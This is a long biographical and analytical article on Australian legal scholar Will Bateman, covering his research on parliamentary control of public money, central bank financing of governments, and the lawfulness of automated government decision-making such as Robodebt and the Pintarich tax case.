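# Will Bateman: career and work on public law, public finance and government use of AI

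## Legal career and work on public money, central banks and climate

Will Bateman is an Australian legal scholar and a professor at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. He writes about the law of public money and governments' use of artificial intelligence. Both of his books are on public money, and he has written less about AI. His work on AI matters because governments now use software to decide, or help decide, what people owe and what they are entitled to, under laws that parliaments mostly wrote with human officials in mind. One example is Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for raising welfare debts from averaged income, which was unlawful.

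Bateman's field is public law, the law that creates, limits and supervises government power. Suppose a man claims a disability benefit. An act of parliament sets the conditions and gives an official the power to grant or refuse the claim. Lawyers call this a statutory power, and it goes no further than the act allows. If the official refuses, the man can ask a court for judicial review. The court will decide whether the refusal was lawful, not whether he deserved the money. It will consider, for instance, whether the official applied the test in the act and gave the man a fair chance to put his case. If the refusal was unlawful, the court will usually set it aside and send the claim back for a new decision.

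### Education, practice and academic posts

Bateman's first degrees were a BA and an LLB from the Australian National University (ANU). ANU's profile of him then lists work in appellate litigation, commercial disputes and banking. He was a solicitor at the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills and an associate (a judge's legal assistant) to Justice Steven Rares of the Federal Court and Justice Stephen Gageler of the High Court, Australia's highest court. He also holds an LLM and a PhD from Cambridge.

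Bateman's legal practice overlapped with his academic work, although the profile puts it "before academia". In the acknowledgements to *Public Finance and Parliamentary Constitutionalism* (2020), which grew out of his doctorate, he recalls meetings with his supervisor, David Feldman, between 2014 and 2017, and says his time with Gageler came during a "doctoral intermission". He was back in Cambridge by early 2017.

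He was a senior lecturer at ANU by May 2020, when Neilson (2020), *Law scholar named chief investigator of AI project*, reported his appointment as a chief investigator on Humanising Machine Intelligence, an ANU project on the ethics, law and politics of data and AI. He seems to have been promoted to associate professor around the end of that year, since two pieces he published in December 2020 give different ranks. Macro Musings (2023), an economics podcast, introduced him in November 2023 as associate professor and associate dean of research. He later became a full professor at the ANU College of Law, Governance and Policy, according to *Will Bateman*, a profile by Paris IAS, the French research institute where he is spending the 2026–27 academic year. ANU's own profile still lists him as Associate Dean for Research at the "ANU College of Law", the college's older name, so the associate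 dean title may be out of date.

Bateman has advised the Bank of England, the House of Lords and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to his Singapore Management University profile.

### Who controls public money

If the man in the example wins his claim, the money must come from public funds, which lawyers in the British tradition learn are controlled by parliament. This doctrine goes back to A. V. Dicey, whose *Law of the Constitution* (1885) described a "system of parliamentary control". Under it, every tax and every item of spending needs an act of parliament, and a public auditor checks that departments spent the money as the law directed. Textbooks and treasuries still repeat the doctrine, and New Zealand's parliament made it a heading in the Constitution Act 1986.

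Bateman argues that it does not accurately describe what happens. Executives, meaning ministers and their departments, led by the treasury, do all the financial planning. They can veto financial legislation, and they decide when and how the state borrows and what form the public accounts take. Parliaments pass the financial laws that executives prepare, and their review of the spending afterwards is weak. Courts have no regular role outside tax disputes, where they do not always side with parliament.

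Much of Bateman's evidence comes from statutes that Dicey passed over or read selectively. Dicey praised the Exchequer and Audit Departments Act 1866 for completing parliament's control, but the act also let the Treasury refuse a department money that parliament had granted, direct the auditor to carry out audits, and set the terms on which it borrowed from the Bank of England. Between 1875 and 1885 debt repayment averaged 35 per cent of public expenditure, more than the military (32 per cent) or civil government (21 per cent), and it was made under standing legislation that needed no annual vote. Early welfare spending was later authorised in the same way. Dicey ignored public borrowing almost entirely, though in 1885 alone the Bank advanced the Treasury £2.5 million, equal to about a fifth of income tax receipts. Bateman thinks Dicey worded his account of the courts carefully because, as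 a barrister, he had himself persuaded the Court of Appeal that judges could not enforce spending legislation against the Treasury.

The book follows this model from Britain through the empire and into Commonwealth constitutions, then examines Britain and Australia between 2005 and 2016. Bateman writes that during the financial crisis the British Treasury spent almost £24 billion bailing out an insolvent commercial bank without parliamentary consent, having decided not to tell parliament of its plans. He calls the spending unlawful and puts it at 6 per cent of central government's main estimates for the 2009 financial year. In 2009 the Treasury also agreed, without asking parliament, to cover the Bank of England's losses on quantitative easing, in which the Bank bought vast quantities of bonds with newly created money.

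The statutes show that parliaments gave control away by law, while the rescue shows that a treasury acted with no law behind it and nobody stopped it. A defender of Dicey could accept much of the statutory history and still reply that parliament keeps a kind of control, because it can take back what it has delegated. The book partly answers this by showing that if the executive can veto financial legislation, parliament cannot easily recover the power on its own initiative. But the disagreement also depends on what "control" means. *Failure of Parliamentary Control* (2020), the book's ninth chapter, addresses this by setting a standard, "financial self-rule", and testing three descriptions against the evidence: executive control, interdependence and parliamentary ratification. Bateman settles on ratification and concludes that it secures only a low level of self-rule. This is more modest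 than the book's opening paradox, that parliaments do not control public finance, might suggest. It is also easier to defend, because parliament's assent can be legally required even if parliament does not decide much.

Cambridge University Press's page for *Public Finance and Parliamentary Constitutionalism* quotes five favourable assessments. Terence Daintith, reviewing the book in the *Public Law Review*, wrote that readers would think twice before using the phrase "parliamentary control". Gageler, in the *Melbourne University Law Review*, wrote that he could name no other legal scholar who had attempted such an exercise since the second half of the nineteenth century. Peter Cane, Tony Prosser and Rosa Lastra welcomed the book for filling a gap or drawing attention to a neglected subject.

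That praise should be discounted somewhat, because publishers choose favourable extracts, which do not show what reviewers disputed. Four of the five reviewers also had ties to Bateman: Gageler had employed him, Cane had shaped his ideas about constitutions, Prosser had commented on the dissertation and Lastra was a co-author. Daintith is the exception, and his praise carries more weight because the book criticises his own earlier study of the subject for not rethinking Dicey thoroughly enough. Cambridge also gave Bateman its 2020 Yorke Prize for his work on public finance and constitutionalism, according to SMU.

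### Central banks as funders of government

Dicey's neglect of the Bank of England led Bateman to study central banks, which he has worked on since. Central banks can create money without a parliamentary vote on the amount. Most of this money is reserves, the balances that commercial banks hold at the central bank. In *The law of central bank reserve creation* (2022), Bateman and Jason Allen set out the legal basis for creating reserves in the dollar, euro and sterling systems. They find the law very obscure for a power of this size and trace how it channels the state's authority over money through parts of the financial system.

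The legal nature of central bank money is disputed. A £10 note is the Bank of England's promise to pay £10, which the Bank can keep only by handing over another £10 note. *Central Bank Money* (Kumhof, Allen and colleagues, 2020), which Bateman co-wrote, questions whether such a promise is a debt. It argues that the usual treatment of central bank money as a liability is left over from the gold standard, when a holder could demand gold in exchange.

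Monetary financing is the creation of public money to support public spending. In *The dysfunctional taboo*, Bateman and van 't Klooster (2023) argue that central banks have done this all along. Economists and central bankers have long considered it irresponsible, arguing that politicians who can print money will print too much and cause inflation. The paper focuses on what it calls sovereign-financing gaps. In a war, a financial panic or a pandemic, a government suddenly needs far more money than it collects in taxes, just when private lenders are least able or willing to lend. The central bank then fills the gap. It can credit the government's account directly, or it can buy government bonds from dealers, which holds up their price and makes it cheaper for the treasury to borrow.

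Bateman and van 't Klooster write that from at least 1866 until 1968, the British parliament voted every year to authorise the Bank of England to supply the full amount of approved public expenditure. In July 1958, when worries over American military involvement in Lebanon and Iraq nearly caused a US Treasury bond sale to fail, the Federal Reserve bought about $1.2 billion of government debt in two days, roughly a tenth of that year's deficit. They contrast these cases with the European Central Bank, whose founding treaty forbids direct financing but allows it to buy bonds in the market. The bank held back in the crisis of 2008 and 2009, partly from a belief that markets should punish governments for large deficits, and they consider that reluctance a major cause of the eurozone debt crisis that followed.

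Central bankers say that they buy bonds to steady markets or stimulate the economy, and that cheaper government borrowing is a side-effect. Bateman criticises this distinction in *Quantitative Easing, Quasi-Fiscal Power and Constitutionalism* (2020), writing that if everything depends on intention, the question must wait for the cross-examination of a central bank governor. But if monetary financing is defined by its effects, quantitative easing qualifies almost automatically, and what the banks were trying to do remains an open question. The Federal Reserve's transcripts from March 2009, quoted in Bateman's article with van 't Klooster, offer better evidence. Opponents of buying Treasury debt warned that it would look like monetising the deficit. One supporter accepted that description and saw no harm in it, so long as inflation expectations stayed stable and the bank remained independent.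 The transcripts show that policymakers understood the fiscal effect and that at least one of them wanted it, but not that funding the government was the committee's main purpose.

In the 2020 essay, Bateman describes a circular flow of money. The treasury pays interest on bonds that the central bank holds, and the law requires the bank to return most of its resulting profit to the treasury. Germany's Bundesbank passed more than €4 billion to the federal government for 2013, enough to account for that year's entire budget surplus. Decisions about which bonds to buy therefore affect what governments can afford, but they don't need the parliamentary votes that taxing and spending require. He proposes more accountability, including committees that would publish summaries of their deliberations and a rule that parliament must vote before a central bank uses powers with direct fiscal consequences.

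Parts of that essay are now out of date. It treated a reversal of quantitative easing as unlikely, but the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England began shrinking their bond holdings in 2022. It also noted that consumer price inflation had not appeared, shortly before prices rose sharply on both sides of the Atlantic. Economists disagree about how much the bond purchases contributed. The constitutional argument holds either way, and is arguably stronger now, because it is harder to justify leaving a power without a vote if it might add to inflation.

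*The Fiscal Fed* (2026), Bateman's second book, takes the American part of the argument furthest. The University of Chicago Press published it in October and describes it as a history based on meeting transcripts, staff notes and accounts. Bateman argues that the Federal Reserve's primary function has always been fiscal, sustaining the market for Treasury borrowing. Other scholars now accept that it has a fiscal role but worry more about where that role leads. In *The Federal Reserve's Fiscal Agent Mandate and the Problem for Central Bank Independence*, Menand and Younger (2026) also find such a mandate in the bank's history, but they look for ways to fulfil it without letting the Treasury dominate monetary policy. Bateman's position raises the same difficulty, because once a central bank's support for government borrowing is accepted as normal and legitimate, it needs some limit other than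 a taboo.

### Sustainable investing and recent projects

Climate is a much smaller part of Bateman's work. ANU and Paris IAS both list sustainable investing among his research fields, but the three key publications in his Paris IAS profile are all about public finance and central banks. In the 2020 essay, he mentions the gradual decarbonisation of the financial industry as one of the public goods that central banks may come to pursue when they buy assets. This fits his larger argument, since a central bank that favoured green bonds would be making another choice of the kind that legislatures normally make.

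ANU's records list a project with Allen and Gerhard Dannemann, from January 2020 to December 2022, without giving its title. It is very probably the Australian part of a study of F. A. Mann, a German lawyer who emigrated to England in 1933 and became an authority on the law of money. The German Research Foundation's entry for that study, *F.A. Mann (1907-1991)*, lists Allen and then Dannemann as applicants and Bateman as a cooperation partner, though it dates the study from 2019 to 2024. The researchers used the large correspondence Mann left to trace his influence on English, German, European and international law.

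A second untitled project runs from 1 September 2026 to 30 June 2027, the same dates as Bateman's fellowship in Paris. There, according to Paris IAS, he is studying how central banks dealt in foreign currencies between 1995 and 2025, as trade and finance opened up and then began to close again. He compares the Federal Reserve, the Eurosystem with the Banque de France, the Swiss National Bank and a private bank that settles currency trades. His wider aim is to develop a democratic constitutional theory that includes public economic institutions.

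### Public money and government AI

Bateman's profiles present his work on finance and his work on AI as separate lines of research, so any connection between them is an interpretation of the texts. A plausible connection is a shared concern with the limits of executive power. In his books and articles on money, Bateman repeatedly asks what parliament actually authorised and who would notice if the executive went further. In his 2020 article on automation, he asks a similar question about software that exercises powers which statutes give to officials. His 2021 Model Law, a draft statute that would make governments register their algorithmic decision-systems, is meant to address the difficulty of noticing when the executive goes too far.

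The parallel is weaker when it comes to the courts. Almost nobody can sue over an unlawful bank rescue, and the last chapter of the 2020 book has a section called "Law without Judges". A person whose benefit claim is refused by a computer can, at least in theory, seek judicial review.

In the 2020 book, Bateman thanks a Cambridge friend, "Dr Julia Powels", who "ensured technology was on my radar". This is evidently Julia Powles, his co-author on the 2021 Legal Audit of government AI.

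## 2019-2020: the Humanising Machine Intelligence project and the case against automating legal powers

ANU launched the Humanising Machine Intelligence project (HMI) in 2019, under the philosopher Seth Lazar, to design data and AI systems that a democracy could accept as legitimate. The university promised it more than A$1.5 million a year for at least three years through its Grand Challenges scheme, which funds researchers from different disciplines to work together on a large problem. According to ANU's launch notice, the aim was to design "Australian values" into AI. Lazar said he did not assume that Australians shared one set of values. He wanted them to decide which values to build in the same way they settle other disagreements, through voting, public discussion and press scrutiny.

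The launch notice describes a team of philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists but does not mention lawyers. By August 2020, when ANU was advertising for doctoral students, HMI had ten chief investigators from philosophy, computer science, political science, sociology and law. ANU Law School's *Law and Technology* page repeats much of the launch notice's wording but adds "legal scholars" and names two, Bateman and Damian Clifford. Clifford's other projects are about consumer consent, manipulation by online platforms and fairness in European data protection law, so he mostly studied businesses while Bateman studied the state.

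HMI divided its research into four themes. "Automating governance" covered how governments and platforms use AI to exercise power. Two of its tasks closely match Bateman's work: checking whether algorithmic decisions in the public sector were consistent with existing public law, and drafting model regulation. "Personalisation" covered targeted advertising, news feeds and prices. "Algorithmic ethics" was about how to build moral considerations into machines that act without human supervision, such as autonomous vehicles. "Human-AI interaction" covered the mistakes people predictably make when using automated systems, and whether relying on such systems weakens their moral skills.

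By 2023 HMI had more than 40 members and its director was the computer scientist Lexing Xie, according to Safe and Responsible AI's *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023), a notice from a training programme at the University of Texas. The notice gives 2018 as the year HMI formed, perhaps because the group came together before its public launch.

### How Bateman came to the subject

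Bateman wrote his main article on automation before his appointment to HMI was reported on 28 May 2020. He dated the working paper, *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, 1 October 2019. A notice from that month, headed *Robo-debt offers lessons for closing AI gaps in public administration*, listed him among the speakers at an ANU conference on technology and public law planned for 1 November. The *Australian Law Journal* published the article in its seventh issue of 2020.

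So the appointment, at least as Neilson reported it, did not start Bateman's interest in the subject, and the dates do not show what did. HMI already existed when he wrote the paper, and he may have been talking to its members, or have joined it, months before the news report. His thanks to Powles for keeping technology on his radar suggest that the interest went back to Cambridge.

Bateman told Neilson that he was also running a "major research project" with the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, on updating public law to protect people's rights in the age of AI. This is probably the project that ANU Law School lists under his name as "Model legal regulation of AI in the public sector", which aimed to produce "concrete solutions", including model legislation. A model statute followed in May 2021 as an HMI policy paper. The NSW Ombudsman, which handles complaints about government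 in New South Wales, also thanks him in its report *The new machinery of government* (2021) for commenting on early drafts.

### What public law expects of a decision-maker

In the article, Bateman identifies three assumptions in public law doctrine about the decision-maker who exercises a statutory power. The first is that the decision-maker has the cognitive capacity to understand complicated legal texts and to respond when circumstances change quickly. The second is that clear reasons can accompany each use of the power. The third is that legal responsibility falls by default on a human being, who also bears political and social responsibility for what the government does.

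Courts apply these doctrines as standards in judicial review, so an agency that automates a power takes on high legal risk, however efficient its system. Bateman concludes that until automated systems meet the standards, lawyers should be sceptical of suggestions that statutory powers can be automated. In the abstract of the published version, *Algorithmic Decision-making and Legality* (2020), he writes "very sceptical".

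Some Australian statutes entitle a person to written reasons for a decision. In *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021), Anna Huggins, a law professor in Queensland, quotes Bateman's view that these reasons must come from whoever actually exercised the power, not from "a lawyer or public relations expert". On this reading, an agency cannot fix an unexplained computer decision by having someone else write a good justification afterwards.

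Bateman's conclusion is conditional, and what could change it differs for each assumption. Better software might one day meet the standards for interpreting a text and giving reasons, because these are abilities. No improvement in software will supply responsibility, which is not an ability, but the law places it on a human only by default, and parliament can change that default. Some Australian acts already treat a computer's decision as that of the official in charge.

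The conclusion is also stated for statutory powers in general, though it fits some much better than others. If an act requires an official to issue a fishing licence to any adult who pays the fee, there is little to interpret and the reasons for the decision are obvious. The argument is strongest for powers that call for judgement.

### One power, two kinds of software

Suppose a tax act fines people $900 for filing late and lets the commissioner waive the fine if satisfied that the person had a "reasonable excuse". Maria files eleven weeks late. Her father had a stroke in the week her return was due, and she moved to another city to look after him.

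The tax office first tries rule-based automation, software that applies fixed if-then rules. Its programmers turn "reasonable excuse" into a list. The system waives the fine if the applicant was in hospital on the due date or lives in a declared disaster area, and otherwise refuses. Maria was not the patient, so it refuses her request. The programmers can add carers to the list, but the phrase in the act also covers excuses that nobody has thought of yet, which no list can include. The law also changes, and Huggins cites a count showing that parliament amended the main income tax act every 3.4 weeks on average between 2013 and 2017.

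This system is good at giving reasons in one respect, because it can report exactly which conditions Maria failed to meet. But that report is also good evidence of a legal error. An official with a discretion must not "fetter" it by following a fixed rule and refusing to consider anything outside it. According to Huggins, Justice Melissa Perry of the Federal Court has suggested that using pre-programmed rules for discretionary decisions without human oversight could amount to a failure to exercise the discretion at all. It is also hard to say who is responsible, because the commissioner, who has the power, never saw Maria's claim, and the programmers who shaped the result have no power under the act.

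The tax office then tries machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data. It trains a model on 200,000 old claims and their outcomes. The model gives Maria's claim a 31 per cent chance of success, and the system refuses anything below 50. This may be an improvement on the list, because the model can pick up that officials usually excused carers even though nobody wrote that down as a rule. But the model also picks up officials' mistakes, and old claims are a poor guide to a new kind of emergency. Nobody, including the programmers, chose the test Maria failed, and the reasons she can be given are worse than before. An analyst might show that her filing history and postcode lowered her score, but that does not tell her why caring for a sick father is not a reasonable excuse.

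Putting an official at the end of the process helps only if the official thinks about the claim. An official who approves 400 machine refusals a day has probably not considered Maria's father. Huggins cites Bateman on whether officials who rely on a system's output without an "active intellectual process" of their own have considered the relevant matters.

### The letter in Pintarich

A real dispute over a similar power reached the Full Federal Court in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive all the interest. The tax act allows the office to do this where, for example, special circumstances make it fair and reasonable. Huggins argues that nobody can reduce such a test to if-then rules.

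In December 2014, after speaking to Pintarich and his accountant, a tax officer typed some details into a computer template and sent the resulting letter without checking it. According to the letter, the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015, which implied that it had waived nearly all of the $335,000. Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on the last day. Eight months later a second officer told him that the letter was a mistake and refused the waiver. In May 2016 the first officer allowed part of it. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already made its decision in the 2014 letter.

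He lost by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter expressed a conclusion that the officer had never reached, so there was no decision. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal concept of a decision should adapt as governments automate, and that whether a decision has been made depends on the facts. The officer whom the office assigned to the request had discussed it with the taxpayer, entered the information and sent out the result. In Kerr's view, the office could not disown the letter. *The Thought Problem and Judicial Review of Administrative Algorithms* (Tan 2023) offers a principle that supports him, which is that an algorithm's output should be treated as a decision if outsiders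 would understand the agency's conduct as the product of a thinking person. A letter about payment arrangements with an official's signature block would seem to qualify.

*Pintarich* is weaker evidence about AI than its fame suggests, because no software weighed the taxpayer's circumstances. A person typed the figures, and a template put the wrong words around them. The majority also said it was deciding only what counted as a decision under one section of the tax act. Still, the reasoning fits Bateman's account of the law well, because two judges treated a human mind as part of what makes something a decision.

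It also shows that this requirement can hurt the people it might be expected to protect. If a computer had waived Maria's fine, the tax office could later say that nobody had made a decision. Huggins goes further and warns that courts may be unable to review fully automated discretionary decisions under the main federal judicial review statute. She says this gives agencies a "perverse incentive" to automate completely, a phrase she takes from *Revitalising Public Law* (Ng and colleagues, 2020). The danger is probably smaller for refusals than for favourable decisions. If a computer's refusal is not a decision, the official arguably still owes Maria one, and a court could order the official to make it.

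### Whether existing law is enough

Other scholars have been more hopeful than Bateman about what judicial review can do. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, drew on administrative law and data protection law to set out questions for English judges reviewing machine-learning systems. She asks how a court should examine a system that an agency is using, while Bateman asks whether lawyers should accept the transfer of the power at all. Their views on the duty to give reasons are similar. Huggins cites Cobbe for the point that explaining how an algorithm works may not satisfy a duty to explain why it produced a particular decision.

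Williams (2021), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, is more confident about automated decisions. She points out that human officials act on hunches and prejudices and treat like cases differently. This is a fair challenge to Bateman, because the law assumes a capable and responsive official, and real officials are not always like that. Williams also argues that an opaque system can still be tested. An agency can measure how many deserving cases the system misses and how many undeserving ones it lets through, then decide which error matters more. She thinks judicial review could control such systems if judges became more sophisticated about them.

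Her main example is *Bridges*, a 2020 case in which the English Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully. In the deployments for which the police gave figures, the system produced 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. Of the alerts for women, 82 per cent were false, compared with 66 per cent for men. A police officer testified that he had seen no sign of bias. The supplier would not give details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The court held that the force had its own duty to check for unacceptable bias, and that the supplier's secrecy did not excuse the force from that duty.

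*Bridges* shows that judges can find a system's use unlawful without fully understanding how it works. But the claim succeeded under Britain's equality and human rights legislation, and Australia has no national human rights act. Also, the software only flagged faces for police officers and did not exercise a legal power itself, so the case does not answer Bateman's question about who may hold such a power.

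In a 2017 article that Huggins quotes, Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, and David Lehr argued that machine learning "can comfortably fit" within conventional administrative and constitutional law. Coglianese has since defended the idea of a largely automated state, arguing that well-tested systems would be more accurate and consistent than officials. He compares an algorithm to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a company for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. Coglianese does worry that automation would mean a loss of empathy, and he would rather give people a right to empathy than a right to a human decision.

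His argument relies on American courts being willing to defer to agencies on technical questions. It is harder to make in Australia because, as Huggins explains, the constitution leaves it to the courts to decide what a statute means, and judges do not defer to an agency's interpretation even when the statute is unclear. If the tax office's software applies the wrong meaning of "reasonable excuse", good test results will not make its decisions lawful.

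The thermometer comparison also fails for the powers that matter most to Bateman's argument. A second thermometer can check the first one's reading of food, but no instrument can check whether an excuse is reasonable. The tax office can test its model only against the judgements of officials or courts, and Williams can count the deserving cases that a system missed only after somebody has judged which cases were deserving. Testing works well for questions of fact, such as whether two income records match. For questions of judgement, it shows at most that the software's outputs match people's judgements, and the law still depends on those people to decide the right answers.

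Huggins's position is closest to Bateman's. She finds that programmers can lose a statute's meaning when they turn it into code, that the majority in *Pintarich* left a gap between the law and automated practice, and that the rule against biased decision-makers does not suit software. The test for bias is whether the decision-maker had a closed mind, which is hard to apply to a skewed dataset. She also identifies a difficulty particular to Australia: federal courts can rule only on actual disputes, so an agency cannot ask a judge in advance whether its code applies the act correctly. By the time somebody sues, the system may have repeated an error thousands of times, as happened with Robodebt.

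Bateman advises scepticism, but Huggins proposes reforms that together would deal with more of the problem than lawyers' caution can. She wants an independent body to audit systems before agencies use them, records of how programmers interpreted the law, and human review of some kinds of decision. She would also give people a right to know when a computer has decided their case and on what basis.

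But her support for Kerr's dissent has a drawback that she does not fully address. If courts accept that a decision needs no human mental process, it will be easier for people to challenge automated decisions and to hold agencies to them. It will also be easier for agencies to defend automation as lawful, because they will no longer face one of the main objections to it.

### Language models and the shortage of cases

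Most of these arguments are older than the large language models that governments now use. Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, said in a speech that these models had made it far easier for civil servants without technical training to use AI in their work. A language model can read the tax act, the court decisions on "reasonable excuse" and Maria's letter, and write a decision that discusses her father's stroke. This comes close to meeting Bateman's standard on interpretation. It also makes Huggins's 2021 observation, that researchers had not yet built systems that could fully interpret statutes, out of date.

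The other two standards have not shifted as much. A model can write fluent reasons that do not reflect how it reached its answer, which is a serious defect if reasons must come from whoever exercised the power. Improving a model also does not make it any more responsible to parliament or the public. As software improves, Bateman's case depends less on what computers cannot do and more on who should answer for the result.

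A different problem for the optimists is that few people go to court. *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, notes that Britain has more legal provisions on automated decisions than Australia but has seen very few challenges in ten years. It expresses doubt that the extra law has made government more responsible or helped those who sue, and calls for research on how the rules work in practice. The low number of cases does not prove that judicial review has failed, because some agencies withdraw a system when someone threatens to sue. Williams mentions two British examples, an algorithm for grading school exams and a tool for sorting visa applications.

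Australia may have to rely on the courts anyway. Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed Australian public interest litigators, activists and legal scholars for *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, and argue that new regulation of automated decisions faces political and geopolitical obstacles, so holding governments to account will depend at least partly on enforcing existing laws. Someone like Maria would have to find out that a computer had refused her claim, then find a lawyer willing to go to court over $900.

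## May 2021: scoring the law on four government uses of AI

In May 2021 Bateman turned from what the law expects of a decision-maker to how well it protects people when governments use AI. *Legal Audit of AI in the Public Sector* (Bateman and Powles, 2021) scored the law governing each of four real systems out of 24. Julia Powles, then a legal scholar at the University of Western Australia, had already investigated one of the cases, a British hospital trust's transfer of patient records to Google DeepMind, with the journalist Hal Hodson. HMI published the audit as a policy paper, with support from the Minderoo Foundation.

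The audit's premise is that AI changes the balance of power between officials and citizens. Public law assumes that officials have roughly the same mental and physical abilities as the people they govern. An official can read only so many files and remember only so many faces, and most people can follow how an official reasons. Software frees a government from many of those limits and can make its decisions harder to follow. The 2020 article's three assumptions concerned individual decision-makers, and the audit extends the idea to government as a whole.

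The audit defines AI very broadly, to cover automation, machine learning, mass surveillance and "data archiving/networking", meaning large digital archives and the networks that move their contents. Few computer scientists would call a hospital's patient database AI. The broad definition suits an argument about power, because a database can give a government an advantage over citizens even without machine learning, but it also means that some of the scores are about privacy law.

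### Three complaints about the law

Bateman and Powles complain that the law lags behind the technology, that it is piecemeal, and that governments prefer guidance to binding rules. On the lag, they point out that governments began automating tax and welfare work in the 1970s, yet by 2021 no advanced economy had a comprehensive law on its own use of AI. (The European Union has since passed an AI Act, which covers many public uses.)

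Their main example of piecemeal law is a pair of social security provisions. In 1998 the British parliament allowed an official's decision to also be made "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". In 2001 Australia's parliament let the head of the welfare department use computer programs for any decision the head could make, and treated the program's decision as the head's own. Both countries copied the formula into laws on subjects such as immigration, citizenship and biosecurity.

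The Australian provision settles the question that divided the judges in *Pintarich*, because it makes a program's output a decision even if no human has thought about it. But neither provision limits the kinds of decision a computer may make or requires anyone to test the program or tell the public about it.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further and restricts decisions that software makes alone. But it lets governments create exceptions by law, and Bateman and Powles thought Robodebt might have fit one.

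Australia's AI ethics framework was voluntary. Canada had a directive on automated decisions, but the "severe consequences" for an official who breached it were limited to losing performance pay. The British government was still choosing guidance in March 2023, when its white paper ruled out new AI laws and left the matter to existing regulators, according to the University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*.

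### The six criteria

Bateman and Powles judge the law by six criteria. They derive these from what they think any liberal democracy requires: free elections, officials who stay within legislation, independent courts, and a core of personal liberties that the state may suspend only when its survival is at stake.

Knowledge means voters understand how a government uses a technology well enough to decide whether to allow it. The standard is whether an 18-year-old can understand the system as well as she understands how a human official reaches a decision. Assent means citizens have approved the specific use in advance, through parliament. Personhood means the government treats people as individuals rather than assuming they will behave like others with similar records.

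Basic protections are legal rules that guard liberties such as privacy, property and equal treatment when the government uses AI. Contestability means people can challenge any use before an independent judge who understands the technology, and get an answer quickly. Remedial action includes compensation, the return of property and orders to stop. Each criterion is scored from 0 (no compliance) to 4 (excellent compliance).

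Assent is the hardest criterion to satisfy. Legislation must name the type of technology, describe how it works in enough detail for people to check and challenge it, and state its benefits and possible harms, all in language an ordinary citizen can follow. The reasoning is that AI gives the state new power over citizens, so they should approve it afresh, normally through their representatives. A general permission to use "computer programs" cannot count, because a member of parliament who voted for it in 2001 could not have known what kind of program it would later cover.

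Such a vote might achieve little if parliaments merely ratified bills on government AI, as Bateman found they mostly do with financial laws. The audit mentions a Washington State law specifically on facial recognition whose sponsor in the state senate was a Microsoft employee. Still, a bill would require a government to describe its system in public before using it.

### Law or ethics

Bateman and Powles decline to use "AI ethics" as their standard. They argue that governments gain legitimacy by giving people concrete ways to challenge harmful behaviour, mainly through legislation and courts. They accept that ethical debate about AI is valuable, but call a focus on ethics an "unhelpful distraction" that draws attention from practical reforms to abstract topics "designed to be endlessly debated". They also note that large technology companies seem to prefer this focus to a debate about legality.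 It was bold to publish this argument through HMI, which itself works on algorithmic ethics.

I think the case for ethics guidance is reasonable but limited, because a person who receives an unlawful demand for money cannot enforce a guideline. An agency can issue guidance in weeks and revise it as the technology changes, while legislation may take years. Guidance can also cover design choices that a court would probably never review, such as whether to print a telephone number on a letter. The audit's own criteria are also ethical. The idea that a government must treat people as ends in themselves comes from moral philosophy, and somebody had to argue for it before any parliament could enact it.

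### How Robodebt created debts

Australian law bases a person's welfare benefit on what they earn each fortnight, but employers report wages to the tax office for a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt took the employer's figure, spread it evenly over the fortnights in that period, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

Suppose Daniel is out of work from July to December, correctly declares no income and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. In January he stops claiming and starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, and he earns $26,000 by the end of June. His employer reports this as income for the full year. The software divides it by 26, which gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when he earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200 a fortnight, an income of $1,000 reduces it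 by $400. Although Daniel owes nothing, the software bills him $5,200 for the 13 fortnights, and a 10 per cent penalty raises the bill to $5,720.

Income averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same wage all year. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, it gives wrong results for people without regular full-time hours, especially students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

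The overview from the royal commission into the scheme, which the government set up in 2022, describes how Robodebt changed the department's checks (reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). The department had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer would contact the person and, if that did not settle the matter, ask the employer for exact pay details. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had said to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and the software averaged the income of those who did not.

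Bateman and Powles report that the number of notices rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. Robodebt is weak evidence about sophisticated AI, because a clerk could do the arithmetic and officers had occasionally used averaging before. It is better evidence of what can happen when software makes it almost free to send a doubtful demand.

### The reviews and the score

People challenged Robodebt in several forums, including the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider individual decisions. The tribunal found that averaged income did not prove a debt, but it could not order the government to stop using the system, and the government obeyed each ruling while continuing to send demands. The tribunal corrected 0.05 per cent of robodebts, according to a chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023).

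A legal aid agency then challenged a debt in the Federal Court, and in late 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful because no official could have been satisfied, on averaged figures alone, that the person owed the money. A separate class action sought compensation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints but cannot compel agencies to change, criticised the scheme's fairness in reports in 2017 and 2019.

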